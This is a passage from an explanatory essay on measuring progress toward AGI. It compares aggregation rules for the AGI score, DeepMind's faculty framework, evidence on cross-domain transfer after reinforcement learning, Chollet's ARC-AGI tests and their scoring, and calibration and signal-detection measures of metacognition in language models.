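GPT-5's profile contains a zero, which would normally make its geometric mean 0%. Fourati gets 16% by replacing every zero with a millionth of full marks, and describes this as the smallest competence a test could detect. The choice of constant has a large effect. For the ten scores published by Hendrycks and colleagues, the geometric mean is 0% with a true zero, 15% with a millionth in its place and 39% with a hundredth. The scoring is far too coarse to tell a true zero from a millionth or a hundredth, so the test results don't favour any of the three.

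The area is less sensitive to the choice between a true zero and a millionth, which give about 22% and 23%, but it rises sharply with the first real point. If GPT-5 earned one of the ten points for memory storage, its mean would rise from 57% to 58%, while the area would rise from about 23% to about 48%. Fourati notes a similar jump for an imagined successor with three points for memory, and reads it as a sign that modest improvements in the weakest ability can greatly improve a system's coherence. That may be true of memory, but the calculation can't show it, because the formula would produce the same jump if the zero were in musical rhythm.

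Fourati supports the stricter scoring with research on people, whose abilities depend on one another. For example, limits on working memory and processing speed can hold back reasoning and learning. This is a good reason to worry about the zero for memory storage, but a weaker reason to treat all ten abilities as essential. Someone born deaf may earn no points for auditory processing, and would then score 0% for general intelligence by the minimum or the geometric mean, which is absurd. The ordinary mean could still give that person 90%. A sensible rule would have to be based on a judgment about which abilities are indispensable, which can't be derived from an averaging formula.

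The comparison with other benchmarks is also inconclusive. Fourati points out that GPT-5's area of 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, where two versions of the model solved about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's area of 7% is near its 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. But these percentages measure different things, and two near matches could be coincidence. The match disappears in Fourati's second test, which applies the formula to 17 benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro has an area of 67% there but solved 31.1% of ARC-AGI-2.

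That second test shows that the rule can change a ranking. Calculated from the scores in Fourati's table, GPT-5.1's mean is slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, at 58.2% against 56.5%, but its harmonic mean is lower, at about 11% against 17%. The harmonic mean depends on the reciprocals of the scores, so differences between very low scores count most. The largest part of the gap comes from a set of hard mathematics contest problems, on which GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude 1.6%. A test of understanding computer screens, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%, adds less. Without these two tests, GPT-5.1 would also have the higher harmonic mean, at about 52% against 42%, so a buyer who needs neither kind of work would rank it above Claude.

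The same problem affects the individual ability scores. Each of the ten is itself a sum, and in seven of them GPT-5 scores zero on at least one part. Its seven points for on-the-spot reasoning, for example, include none for the card-sorting game. Fourati recalculates that ability as 19% with a weighted geometric mean and about 5% with an unweighted one, and concludes that even the area of 24% should count as an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence. That follows only if a failure at card sorting should almost cancel full marks for deduction, planning and theory of mind.

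### DeepMind's framework of 2026

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide cognition into ten faculties without combining them into a total. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which keep behaviour directed at a goal, for example by planning and resisting habits. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several of the eight. The list comes from psychology, neuroscience and other cognitive science, and the researchers present it as a hypothesis about what a highly general and capable system needs.

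Their evaluation has three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate one ability, vary in format and difficulty, and stay private so that developers can't train on them. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large sample of people. The sample should represent the adult population with at least an upper secondary education.
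3. For each faculty, work out the percentage of people the system outperforms, and plot the ten percentages as a profile.

Percentiles of this kind can differ greatly from raw scores. If most adults answer 95% of questions correctly, a system that answers 90% correctly may outperform only a fifth of them. Without a human sample, nobody can convert GPT-5's nine points for general knowledge into a percentile.

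Burnell and colleagues set no cut-off for AGI, but they say that a system which lags behind people in even one of the ten faculties can't match the generality of human intelligence. A shortfall in one faculty is therefore enough to withhold the label, though the profile has no rule for granting it. A system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. Even then, Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

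Most adults would not score above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would, since the chance of being above the median in each is one half. The real share is larger because cognitive abilities are positively correlated (the positive manifold). Like the standard in the 2023 paper Levels of AGI, this one requires a more even profile than most people have.

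A profile also requires combining scores, because each faculty includes many tasks. Burnell and colleagues leave the method open. Options include averaging the task scores and item response theory, a statistical method that uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how difficult each question is and how able each test-taker is. Burnell and colleagues also ask evaluators to report how uncertain each score is, since a model can give very different answers to the same question at different times.

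The paper's three profiles are of imaginary systems because the tests needed to profile a real one didn't exist. To obtain some of these tests, DeepMind and Kaggle, a data science competition website, ran a contest with $200,000 in prizes. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, it covered the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing (learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition), accepted entries from 17 March to 16 April 2026, and was due to announce results on 1 June. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), by an entrant in the executive-functions track, says the contest was based on a worry that general benchmarks mix recall with reasoning. The post *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes one team's two entries, on metacognition and executive functions, and reports that the latter won a track prize.

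Entries like these can be used in the first stage. A full profile would also need tests for the other five faculties and a large human sample for all ten, so winning benchmarks alone can't place a model anywhere in the framework.

### The two lists compared

Both lists have ten items, but they divide cognitive abilities differently. The table matches each ability in the AGI score with its nearest equivalents in DeepMind's framework.

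| AGI score | DeepMind's framework |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Memory (knowledge of the world) |
| Reading and writing | Perception and generation of text |
| Mathematics | Reasoning; problem solving |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning; problem solving; planning and flexibility under executive functions; theory of mind under social cognition |
| Working memory | Executive functions |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning; memory of events and procedures |
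| Long-term memory retrieval | Memory; partly executive functions, for producing varied ideas |
| Visual processing | Visual perception; spatial problem solving |
| Auditory processing | Auditory perception; generation of speech |
| Speed | Measured separately, not a faculty |
| No separate component | Attention |
| No separate component | Metacognition |
| Spread over knowledge, reasoning and vision | Social cognition |

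Some of the differences would change a model's result. Speed is worth ten points in the AGI score, and GPT-5 earned only three of them. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to measure speed across all tasks, but they don't treat it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. A developer could raise that part of the AGI score by buying faster computers. Generating images and short videos is worth three points in the AGI score, whereas Burnell and colleagues mention image generation as an ability that AI systems have and people lack. They include control of a body or robot under generation, while Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills.

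Metacognition is the most important omission from the AGI score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* defines it to include knowing one's own limits, estimating how likely an answer is to be right, noticing errors and changing strategy in response. The score's closest measure is the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident inventions such as an account of Napoleon's campaign in South Africa. A system that recognised the limits of its knowledge would earn these points more easily, but so would one that knew more history. A model could therefore reach 100% without anyone asking how confident it was in an answer. Under DeepMind's framework, poor metacognition alone would show that the same model lacked human generality.

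The two groups also disagree about workarounds. A developer can compensate for missing long-term memory by putting months of notes into a model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", which hides a weakness behind a strength. They think it is inefficient and won't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues care about what a system accomplishes, not how, and would test the whole system with its built-in tools. If the notes worked well enough, the system could pass their memory tests, yet a grader following Hendrycks and colleagues could still deny it the points for long-term memory. But Burnell and colleagues say that looking up a historical event on the internet would show that a system can search and would not test its memory.

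### Whether human tests are valid for machines

The main objection to both approaches is that a test validated on people may not measure the same thing in a machine. A test of working memory, for example, has convergent validity among people, since those who do well on it also tend to reason better. A machine might do well on it for a different reason, so its score might not indicate how well it reasons.

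GPT-4's published profile may be an example. The model received full marks for working memory with text, where the tasks include reversing a short list of numbers. A person has to hold the numbers in mind while rearranging them, but a language model still has the list in its input, more like a person who can look at a written copy. If the test measured the same ability in GPT-4 as in people, we would expect the model to show at least some ability to reason about new problems, yet it scored zero for both deduction and induction. This is the pattern we would expect if the objection is right, but coarse marks from one model can't prove that the test fails.

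Hendrycks and colleagues cite research in which many abilities of AI systems rise together with the amount of computation used in pre-training. This resembles the positive manifold, the tendency of people's scores on different cognitive tests to correlate positively. But the abilities may rise together only because bigger training runs improve everything at once, so the correlation doesn't show that they depend on one another inside the model as they seem to in people.

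Hendrycks and colleagues advise evaluators to reword test questions or use similar new ones in case a model has already seen the originals. They define each ability by a description of the task, not by a fixed dataset, so graders can use the best tests available at the time. They usually treat success on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient to demonstrate an ability. They also argue that testing narrow abilities separately exposes weaknesses that a model could work around in a broader task.

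These are good answers to the charge that a model has memorised a test, but they don't address the list-reversal problem, where new numbers would make no difference. The flexibility also means that different graders may arrive at different AGI scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whose judgement is reasonable. If one grader gives a model 57% and another grader gives a second model 63%, readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from the graders.

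Burnell and colleagues expect that some aspects of human cognition won't be relevant to machines and that machines will have abilities outside the list. They say one of the main sources of uncertainty is that a test may not isolate the faculty it is meant to measure, and they want varied formats so that no single unusual kind of question determines a result. They don't have to show that a system works like a brain, because they define faculties by what it achieves, but they still have to show that the scores predict something. They say that researchers have yet to establish how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks.

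The objection weakens the evidence from high scores more than from low ones. A system that gets full marks for reversing a list may still lack a good working memory in the human sense. If it can't tell a user what they discussed yesterday, however, it can't do something most adults do every day, whatever the right theory of memory is. Low scores can also mislead, for instance when a model fails because the format is unfamiliar, but an evaluator can often check for this by asking in another way. GPT-5's zero for memory storage is therefore better evidence that it fell short of a well-educated adult than its ten points for mathematics are that it matched one in that field.

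## Transfer to unfamiliar problems as a criterion

A system can do well on a test because it has seen similar problems before, so many people also require a generally intelligent system to transfer what it has learned to unfamiliar problems. They use "transfer" to mean four different abilities, and a system can have one without having the next.

| Meaning of "transfer" | Evidence needed | A system that has this but not the next |
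|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Good scores in many domains | A model trained separately on maths and law, which would be just as good at law without the maths |
| Cross-domain transfer | A gain in one domain after training in another | A model whose maths training improves its programming, but only on standard exercises |
| Success on unfamiliar problems | Correct answers to problems unlike the training data | A program that wins a new video game after thousands of random moves |
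| Fast learning | A new skill after little practice | |

Claims that a model is general because it passes exams in many subjects usually rest on the breadth of its abilities. Outsiders can't tell whether those abilities support one another, because they can't, for example, retrain a commercial model without law texts and test it again.

### Training in one domain and testing in another

Researchers test for cross-domain transfer by comparing a model before and after training in a single domain. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained one copy to imitate a larger model's worked solutions to maths problems, and another on the same problems by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer.

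The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved outside maths. Its score rose from 42.6% to 57.7% on graduate-level science questions and from 29.7% to 40.6% on programming. The copy trained by imitation did nearly as well in science (55.9%), but its programming score fell to 21.9% and its score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. Training on the same maths problems therefore helped or harmed other abilities depending on the method.

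Huan and colleagues summarise such results in a Transferability Index. For each test, they divide the gain by the model's original score. They average these relative gains within each group of tests, then divide the average for the other group by the average for maths:

Transferability Index = (average relative gain outside maths / average relative gain in maths) × 100%

The copy trained with reinforcement learning has a published index of 79.6% for other kinds of reasoning, which suggests that most of the improvement carried over, but the figure depends heavily on one planning test, ACPBench. The score on that test rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of 511%. Recalculated from the published scores, the index is about 84% with ACPBench and about 15% without it. The low starting score is also doubtful, because *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports 54.3% for the same base model on the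 same test. The model might have scored low because it answered in the wrong format, even though it could plan.

That 2026 paper reuses the maths problems from Huan's group to train both the Qwen model and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model, by reinforcement learning.

| Test | Qwen, before and after | Gemma, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH500) | 75.5% → 87.4% | 80.9% → 82.9% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4% → 35.3% | 30.5% → 30.8% |
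| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4% → 47.3% | 38.1% → 35.9% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |

In science, planning and tool use, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions. Gemma gained only two points in maths, so it had less to transfer, but that doesn't explain its nine-point gain in tool use. A claim that "maths training improves reasoning" needs to specify the model as well as the tests.

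Larger comparisons are no more encouraging about transfer. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models that had received reinforcement learning with their earlier versions. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points on the kinds of task used in training and fell by 3.19 points on other kinds. Outside their training domains, six models improved and twelve got worse, with changes ranging from −28 to +24 points.

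Those models also differed in their training data and methods, so Hu and colleagues trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one on maths, one on programming and one on a mixture of other subjects. No copy made a statistically significant overall gain on tasks outside its training subjects. Maths training improved programming but lowered scores on tasks that depend on knowledge, such as medical and legal questions. Training on the mixture of other subjects improved maths. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports a similarly narrow effect. Maths training improved results on new maths problems, from easy to hard, but barely changed results in programming and science, and it made larger models worse at logic puzzles.

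Training in almost any domain seems to improve a model's maths. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters gained about 20 points on MATH500 whichever of four domains it trained on, but its logic and puzzle scores rose mainly after training in those domains. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes the same asymmetry across six domains. If training in other domains helps with maths about as much as training in maths does, practice in reasoning is probably bringing out maths the model had already learned from its original training text, rather than teaching it new maths.

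*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* offers some evidence about how maths training changes the strategies Qwen uses. The researchers collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after the training, and classified the strategy behind each answer. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, so training made the model favour some strategies over others. But 12.7% of the later answers used a strategy that did not appear among the 16 earlier answers to the same question. This doesn't prove that the model had learned new strategies, because a strategy it used 5% of the time before training would be missing from 16 answers in 44% of cases.

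A domain name such as "code" can hide differences between kinds of training data. Developers often credit code with improving reasoning, but *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) separates executable programs from text that mixes code with explanation. In its pre-training experiments, programs alone improved programming at the expense of complex maths. The mixed text better explained the gains in reasoning, so the benefit may have come from the written-out steps rather than the code.

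### Altered versions of familiar problems

Cross-domain experiments may contain problems like those in a model's training data, so they don't show whether it can solve unfamiliar ones. Researchers look for memorised answers by changing a well-known problem just enough to make the usual answer wrong. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) starts with 25 classic puzzles and adds 149 variants that need similar reasoning but have different answers. The best of the 11 models tested were nearly perfect on the originals but much worse on the variants, often because they gave the original puzzle's solution. Prompts that asked for more structured thinking helped but didn't close the gap.

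*MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic and gives the model examples of the new rules. Models used ordinary arithmetic more often than chance would explain, and weaker models kept doing so even with many examples. These errors are better evidence of reliance on memory than a low score alone, because they match the answers a model would give if it relied on memory.

*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) removes the question from maths word problems and finds that models still give the original answer 20–40% of the time, with GPT-4o at 36.61%. The researchers suspect memorisation, but the models may be guessing the missing question. If a problem describes someone who buys three apples and then four more, most people would guess that it asks for the total. To separate guessing from memory, the researchers could give the same incomplete problems to people, or test the models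 on newly written ones.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that changing a problem's numbers also changes its mathematical constraints, so a lower score could mean that the new version is harder. *ReverseMath* (2026) notes that most altered tests keep the original direction of reasoning, so it inverts problems instead. For example, a question that gives a price and a discount and asks for the sale price could become one that gives both prices and asks for the discount.

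Tests that use variants of known problems are better at exposing memorisation than at demonstrating generality. A sharp drop in score on the variants shows that part of the original score came from familiarity. The absence of a drop shows only that the model can handle a small change to a known problem, which is much weaker evidence of generality than solving an unfamiliar one. Many of the results come from models released in 2025 or earlier and may not hold for current ones.

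### Chollet's definition of intelligence

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. Chollet doesn't use skill at any one task as the measure, because a developer can produce that skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data.

His formula uses algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. For each task, take the shortest program that solves it well enough. Three quantities, each a fraction of that program's length, describe the system's position:

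- **Priors (P)** are the part of the solution already contained in the system before it starts to learn.
- **Experience (E)** is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during practice.
- **Generalisation difficulty (GD)** is the part still missing for someone who has both the initial system and the simplest program that handles the practice examples.

Intelligence is then the average, over a chosen range of tasks, of:

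ω × θ × expected value of [GD / (P + E)]

Here θ is the skill level that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value placed on solving it. Courses of practice that don't bring the system up to θ add nothing to the expected value.

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and a learner's score is the fraction it has to work out divided by the fraction it already had or received in practice. One learner starts with 200 bits and receives 300 in practice, leaving 500 to work out, so it scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. Another starts with 600 and receives 300, leaving 100, so it scores 0.1 / (0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.11. Both reach the same skill, but the first scores nine times as high because prior knowledge adds to the denominator and also leaves less to work out. A language model that has read most of the internet could therefore be very skilled and still score poorly.

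Nobody can calculate this score for a person or a language model, since no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. Evaluators must also choose the range of tasks, their values and the threshold θ. Chollet presents the formula as a guide for research, not as the only correct definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. Someone who has forgotten how to learn quickly but still gives excellent advice would be a hard case for the definition.

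### How the ARC-AGI tests apply it

Chollet's paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test now called ARC-AGI-1 and unrelated to the ARC Challenge exam questions. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must infer the rule and draw the second grid of a new pair. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or to extend a line until it bounces off an obstacle.

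The test holds the terms of the formula roughly constant instead of measuring them. The puzzles limit priors by requiring only basic ideas about objects, goals, counting and geometry, which Chollet considers close to innate. They limit experience by providing only a few examples each. Every puzzle has its own rule, and 200 of the original 1,000 were private, so developers couldn't prepare for them individually. The score is the share of puzzles solved, which is still a measure of skill, but these conditions are meant to make it depend on learning.

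The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the series. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on the newest test, gives the history, and ARC Prize (2025) reports the results for the end of 2025.

| Test | Released | What changed | Selected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Original grid puzzles, about 30 seconds each for a person | About 20% in a 2020 competition; 53.5% in 2024 |
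| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Same format with more steps, about 300 seconds each | By the end of 2025: 24% for the competition winner, 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, 54% for a system built on Gemini 3 Pro |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Interactive games without instructions | Best score at release 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6 |

Scores on the newest test have since risen steeply, notably with GPT-6 Astra, whose result depended on the harness.

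In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the goal. One of the public games, ka59, opens with two characters and two target outlines. The player has to discover that a click switches control between the characters. Later, the player also has to discover that shapes must match and that characters can push things.

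ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes Claude Opus 4.7 playing this game. The model won the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that clicking teleported the active character, because the level could be won despite that mistake. On the second level, it decided that it should click on each target to fill it, and it never recovered. It scored 2.04% on the game. If a test had recorded only whether the model won the first level, the result would have looked like evidence that it understood the controls.

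The score compares the number of actions the system takes with a human baseline:

Level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

A system that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 earns 25% for the level. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels count for 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the total. A system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and fails the last two scores 6/15, or 40%. If it needs twice as many actions as the baseline on those three, it scores 10%.

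The score depends on the choice to square the ratio of human actions to system actions. A system that won every level of every game with twice as many actions as humans would score 25%, compared with 50% without squaring. A score of 25% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a system solved only a quarter of the games. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so a system can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points.

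The human baseline is stricter than it sounds because it excludes people who failed the level. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation considered a game only if at least two of them finished it. For each level, it ranks those who succeeded by their number of actions and takes the upper median, which is third place when four or five people succeed. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one. It does not establish that a typical person could solve them all.

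### Legitimate revision or a moving threshold

There is a good case that the changes to the ARC-AGI series were legitimate, though critics could complain that, with three versions in seven years, its designers make the test harder whenever machines come close to passing it. *ARC-AGI-3* even calls the gap between AI and human intelligence "definitionally a moving target".

ARC Prize's two older tests were no longer measuring what they were designed to measure. In a check that ARC Prize describes, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received puzzles as grids of numbers, with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning still used the test's colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, so it had evidently learned from ARC material. A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on them. The private puzzles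 are then no longer unfamiliar, even though they remain secret. ARC Prize believes that such training, whether deliberate or not, has raised scores on both tests, and says it can't tell by how much.

Chollet also planned from the start to revise the test. In 2019 he listed its weaknesses, expected competitions to reveal shortcuts, and suggested a better version in which the solver could ask for new examples and would be scored on how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3 is close to that idea. The Foundation released preview games for it in July 2025 without waiting for anyone to pass ARC-AGI-2. At the end of that year, nobody had reached the 85% needed for the competition's grand prize on ARC-AGI-2.

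The complaint about changing standards is stronger when it concerns what passing a test was supposed to prove. In 2019 Chollet suggested that a system with human-level results on ARC could learn, from a few demonstrations, a wide range of tasks that normally require human-like intelligence. He called this claim highly speculative. When reasoning models began to score well, the ARC Prize Foundation credited them with some of this ability but concluded that their reasoning was still tied to their knowledge. The newest ARC test then added exploration and setting one's own goals. Both are reasonable to expect from a general intelligence, but failing at them doesn't undo a system's success at inferring rules from examples.

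No score on any version of ARC-AGI would settle whether a system is an AGI. ARC Prize quotes Chollet as saying that AGI will have arrived when people find it impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. This condition has stayed the same as the tests have changed, and it explains why new tests are needed. But it isn't an operational definition, because it doesn't specify who should look for such tasks, how long they should look or how hard a task must be, so a single task that remained hard for AI could delay the judgment indefinitely.

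### From solving new tasks to being general

People who cite these tests as evidence of general intelligence usually rely on three premises:

1. The tasks are new to the system.
2. Nobody prepared the system for this type of task.
3. Success on this type of task stands for success on unfamiliar problems in general.

Secret test sets are good evidence that the tasks are new. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 that the ARC Prize Foundation withholds. Half of the withheld games carry a small risk of leaking, because the Foundation uses them to test commercial models on companies' servers.

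It is much harder to establish whether anyone prepared the system. Chollet distinguishes between situations that are new only to the system and those that are also new to its developer. A puzzle can be new to a program even if the program's author studied hundreds of similar puzzles and wrote their common tricks into the code, but some of the intelligence the program shows is then the author's. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness that researchers had developed on three public games, scored 97.1% on a variant of another game, compared with 0% without the harness. On a different game, the model scored 0% either way. The official ranking therefore uses a short general prompt and no special harness.

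Even people bring some relevant preparation to unfamiliar problems. The human players had never seen these games, but many had presumably played others and knew that levels get harder and that moving things on the screen tends to matter. A criterion that allowed no relevant preparation would rule out everybody. Evaluators have to decide how much to accept, usually without seeing a commercial model's training data.

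The premise that one type of puzzle stands for all unfamiliar problems has the least support. Very narrow systems, which few people would call generally intelligent, have done surprisingly well on ARC. According to ARC Prize, CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters, trains on one puzzle at a time with no other data and solves about 20% of ARC-AGI-1. Another small network, with 7 million parameters, solves 45%. The winner of the ARC-AGI-3 preview competition scored 12.58% on hidden games with a program that learned which actions changed the screen and explored as many of them as it could.

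Even if a system solved nearly every ARC task, someone would still need to show that its score predicts success on other kinds of problems. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had shown this for ARC. The tests deliberately leave out language and acquired knowledge, so a high score is little evidence that a system could handle an unfamiliar legal dispute or a broken boiler. Results may not even carry over between games of the same type. In its report on the first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize (2026) notes that one prizewinner found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden ones.

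Low scores are more informative than high ones, as with tests of human cognitive abilities. Successful human attempts at an ARC-AGI-3 game took a median of about eight minutes, so a model that can read the grid but can't learn the game lacks an ability many ordinary people have.

### Why nobody agrees on the distance between domains

Transfer would be easier to judge if researchers could measure how far a new problem is from what a system already knows. Chollet proposes measuring the distance from one task to another using the shortest program that solves the second. The distance is the fraction of that program that someone with the solution to the first task would still have to write. If 900 of 1,000 bits remain, the tasks are far apart. But researchers can't compute this fraction exactly, and they don't know how to write even a long program that captures everything involved in giving good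 legal advice.

ARC-AGI-3 uses a rough test to keep its games distinct. The test is whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games are probably too similar. This works for small games with definite rules, and the 50% is another cut-off that someone chose.

Elsewhere, researchers mostly use subject names to decide which problems are unfamiliar. Hu's group counts programming as outside the training domain of a maths-only model in its averages for all 18 models, but in another part of the paper it groups maths and programming together as "structured" reasoning, so transfer between them counts as success on similar problems. The same improvement in programming can therefore support a claim of either distant or near transfer. *REASONING GYM* (2025) more clearly separates transfer within a category of reasoning from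 transfer across categories, but the result still depends on where its designers drew the boundaries.

Measuring the distance between two domains by how much training in one helps with the other would be circular, because transfer to a distant domain would then be impossible by definition. Transfer also seems to depend on which domain the learner starts from, whereas a distance is the same in both directions. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, training on a mixture of other subjects improved maths, while maths training made the model worse at knowledge-based tasks.

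## Metacognition as a criterion

Some evaluators require metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, for general intelligence. One reason is that a system has to notice when its usual methods don't apply to an unfamiliar problem. These evaluators usually test metacognition by asking a system how confident it is in an answer and checking whether the answer is right.

Whether a framework includes metacognition depends largely on what the framework describes. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI only by the work a system can do, so self-knowledge matters only if the work suffers without it. DeepMind's 2026 list of mental faculties includes metacognition. The AGI score has no separate component for it, perhaps because the theory behind the score comes from test results, which can't show how well people judge their own answers unless those judgements were recorded. *Levels of AGI*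 defines AGI by performance but includes metacognitive tasks.

### Monitoring, control and introspective report

The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani et al., 2026) finds no agreed definition of metacognition for language models. Some researchers use the word for any model that revises its own output. Psychologists distinguish monitoring from control. A student is monitoring when she suspects that an exam answer is wrong, and exercising control when she reworks it.

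An introspective report is a person's account of what went on in their mind. The survey defines introspection as knowledge that comes from internal states and that outside observers can't access. By that standard, a student who calls herself weak at geometry because of her marks isn't introspecting, since anyone who saw the marks could reach the same conclusion.

A system can monitor itself without using that information to control its behaviour. Liu and colleagues describe models with internal signals that predict success or failure but have little effect on what the models do next. In one case, researchers trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to judge when the model should use software tools. This improved the model's decisions about tool use by drawing on information it already contained.

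### Calibration and sensitivity in two invented models

Most tests of monitoring measure either calibration or metacognitive sensitivity. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the rate of correct answers. Sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. Model A always states 80% confidence. Model B states 99% when it is right and 95% when it is wrong.

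| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence when right | 80% | 99% |
| Confidence when wrong | 80% | 95% |
| Expected calibration error (0 is best) | 0 | 0.18 |
| AUROC2 (0.5 is chance, 1 is best) | 0.5 | 1 |

To calculate the expected calibration error, an evaluator sorts the answers into groups by confidence, often ten groups of equal width. For each group, the evaluator takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and then averages the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more answers:

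Expected calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Model A's answers all fall into one group, where average confidence equals accuracy. Model B's all fall into the 90% to 100% group, where average confidence is 98.2% and accuracy is 80%, so the error is 0.182. Narrower groups that separated 95% from 99% would raise the error to 0.198 with no change in the model's behavior.

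AUROC2 measures sensitivity. The evaluator sets a confidence cut-off and records the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers above it. Plotting these two shares against each other for every cut-off produces a curve, and AUROC2 is the area under it. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A scores 0.5 because every comparison is a tie, and Model B scores 1 because its right answers always have higher confidence than its wrong ones.

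A user who takes the stated confidence at face value is better off with Model A, because Model B gives its wrong answers with 95% confidence. But a user who has checked a few hundred of Model B's answers will know to reject every answer marked 95%, and will then never accept an error. Model A's confidence doesn't help a user choose between answers, however many they check. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses a similar pair of models to argue that ranking models by calibration error can favor the wrong one.

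Model B also shows why good monitoring is not enough. If every question had only two options, it could get every question right by switching each answer marked 95%. Its 80% accuracy would then be a failure of control.

### From d′ to the M-ratio

AUROC2 depends on how hard the questions are for the model. To correct for this, Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, recommend signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well people tell two things apart from their bias towards one response. If a model has to decide whether a sentence is positive or negative, for example, the theory treats the evidence as a position on a line. Positive and negative sentences produce two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and the model answers "positive" whenever the evidence lies beyond some point.

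1. **d′** is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. A model that answers "positive" for 80% of positive sentences and 20% of negative ones has a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.84), or 1.68. One that does so for 95% and 50% has a d′ of 1.64. It makes more mistakes because it leans towards "positive", but it separates the two kinds almost as well.
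2. **An ideal observer** bases its confidence on all the evidence behind its answer, so it is less sure of sentences near the dividing point. Its d′ determines how informative its confidence can be.
3. **Meta-d′** is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings the model actually gave.
4. **The M-ratio** is meta-d′ divided by d′. If meta-d′ is 1.2 and d′ is 1.68, the M-ratio is 0.71, so the confidence ratings reflect only part of the information behind the answers. A ratio above 1 suggests that the ratings draw on information that the answers did not use.

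The correction can matter a lot. Under the theory's standard assumptions, an unbiased ideal observer with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time and has an AUROC2 of about 0.66. One with a d′ of 3 is right 93% of the time and has an AUROC2 of about 0.90. Both use their information perfectly and have an M-ratio of 1, but someone who looked only at AUROC2 would think the second had much better self-knowledge.

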